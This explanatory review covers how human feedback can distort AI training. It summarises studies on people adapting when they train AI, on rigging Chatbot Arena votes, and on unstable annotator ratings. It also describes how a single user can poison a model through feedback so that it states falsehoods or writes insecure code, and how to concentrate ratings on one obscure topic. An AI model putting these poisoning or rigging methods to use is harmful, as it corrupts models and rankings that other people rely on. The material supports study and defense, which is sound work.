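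Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In that article, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the setting may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

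Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) tested whether people work out which answers would benefit them. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, either their own or other people's. These participants rejected low offers, even though accepting them would have earned more at the time and taught the AI to accept low offers later. This suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

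This affects which lies a developer should expect. Subtracting a rival's reward from one's own, or pretending to be worst off, takes a kind of calculation these participants didn't make. Exaggerating how much one cares is simpler, and people might do it without thinking of it as strategic.

People may also ignore information about training. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices, but most didn't read how it would do so. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected unfair offers more often. Because participants chose whether to read, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. If the same is true of feedback on chatbots, publishing an aggregation rule would change the behavior of only a few people, though possibly the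 most motivated ones.

These experiments show fairly clearly that people adapt when they know an algorithm is learning from them. But none of them had people with opposing preferences compete over one shared model, so it is still uncertain whether people would misreport at a rival's expense, and how well they would do it.

### How much a few people can change

Public model rankings give some idea of how much a few votes can matter. Chatbot Arena's ranking comes from the same kind of fit as a pooled reward. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing just 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). In those two votes, the second-placed model had surprisingly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

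This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two leading models must have been nearly tied and the researchers searched for the most influential votes after the fact, which a voter can't do in advance. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changes the top team in the NBA data, where nobody suspects manipulation. How a developer collects votes also matters. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

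Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred added votes could raise a chosen model's rank. They didn't try this on the live site, and they had warned Chatbot Arena of the threat in September 2024. The site already had some protections, such as checks for bots and unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimate that an attack would cost only a few hundred dollars if a site has no safeguards. The defenses they propose include verifying accounts, limiting how fast people can vote, and detecting malicious votes.

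Vote rigging targets a ranking, usually for publicity, and the attacker may not care which answers are better. Rankings don't train models directly, although developers use them to evaluate models and design new ones. Hillel and colleagues study a more direct danger, that one user's feedback could change what a model tells everyone. They report that a single user with no special access could make a model state false facts, write insecure code, or produce fake financial news without noticeably affecting its general abilities.

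Their main tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them malicious. When the researchers put the malicious examples directly into the training data, the model gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Those figures are an upper limit, because an ordinary user has less control over the data. A tenth is also a very large share for one person to contribute, although Hillel and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data.

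A user's share of all feedback can also be a poor guide to their influence on a particular topic. Suppose a developer collects a million ratings, and one person submits 200 of them, all on an obscure subject that only 50 other ratings address. That person provides 0.02% of all ratings but 80% of those on that subject.

These experiments concern sabotage, but a strategic user could exploit the same weakness. A company might rate answers about its own products, or a campaign group might rate answers about its cause, while everyone else rates answers on other topics. A developer could reduce this risk by capping how much any account contributes on one topic, though a group with many accounts could get around the cap.

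None of these studies documents stakeholders gaming the reward model of a commercial chatbot. Pranksters did corrupt Microsoft's Tay, but that was closer to sabotage than to a dispute among people who wanted a useful chatbot. Strategic feedback would also be hard to recognize, because an exaggerated preference looks the same as a sincerely strong one.

### Answers without a settled preference

People can misreport a preference only if they have one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect any settled preference, especially on questions about values. They examined pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar content, on a 100-point scale, in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the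 same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the content was identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real opinion. That figure applies only to this small set of inconsistent ratings, not to all ratings. In PluriHarms, they compared ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and about 17% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points.

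Such errors may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern.

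Carelessness can have a similar effect. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimates that if 10% of Chatbot Arena votes were careless, two of the three models it examined could move by five places, and notes that careless votes are often impossible to distinguish from honest votes between two equally good answers. But carelessness probably doesn't fully explain unstable ratings, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent answers even from annotators who passed attention checks.

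Strategyproofness doesn't help with unstable answers, because its definition compares an honest report of $r_i$ with a false one. If a person's answer depends on the wording of the question, there may be no single $r_i$ to report. A developer can learn more by repeating some questions, rewording others, and letting people say they have no opinion. Discarding everyone who answers inconsistently would be risky, because some of them may be honestly torn.

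Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but people are also least likely to disagree about these comparisons. On contested questions, where some people have a reason to exaggerate, many others may have no firm view. If those without a firm view answer roughly at random, their answers largely cancel out, and a small group that always gives the same answer can decide the result.
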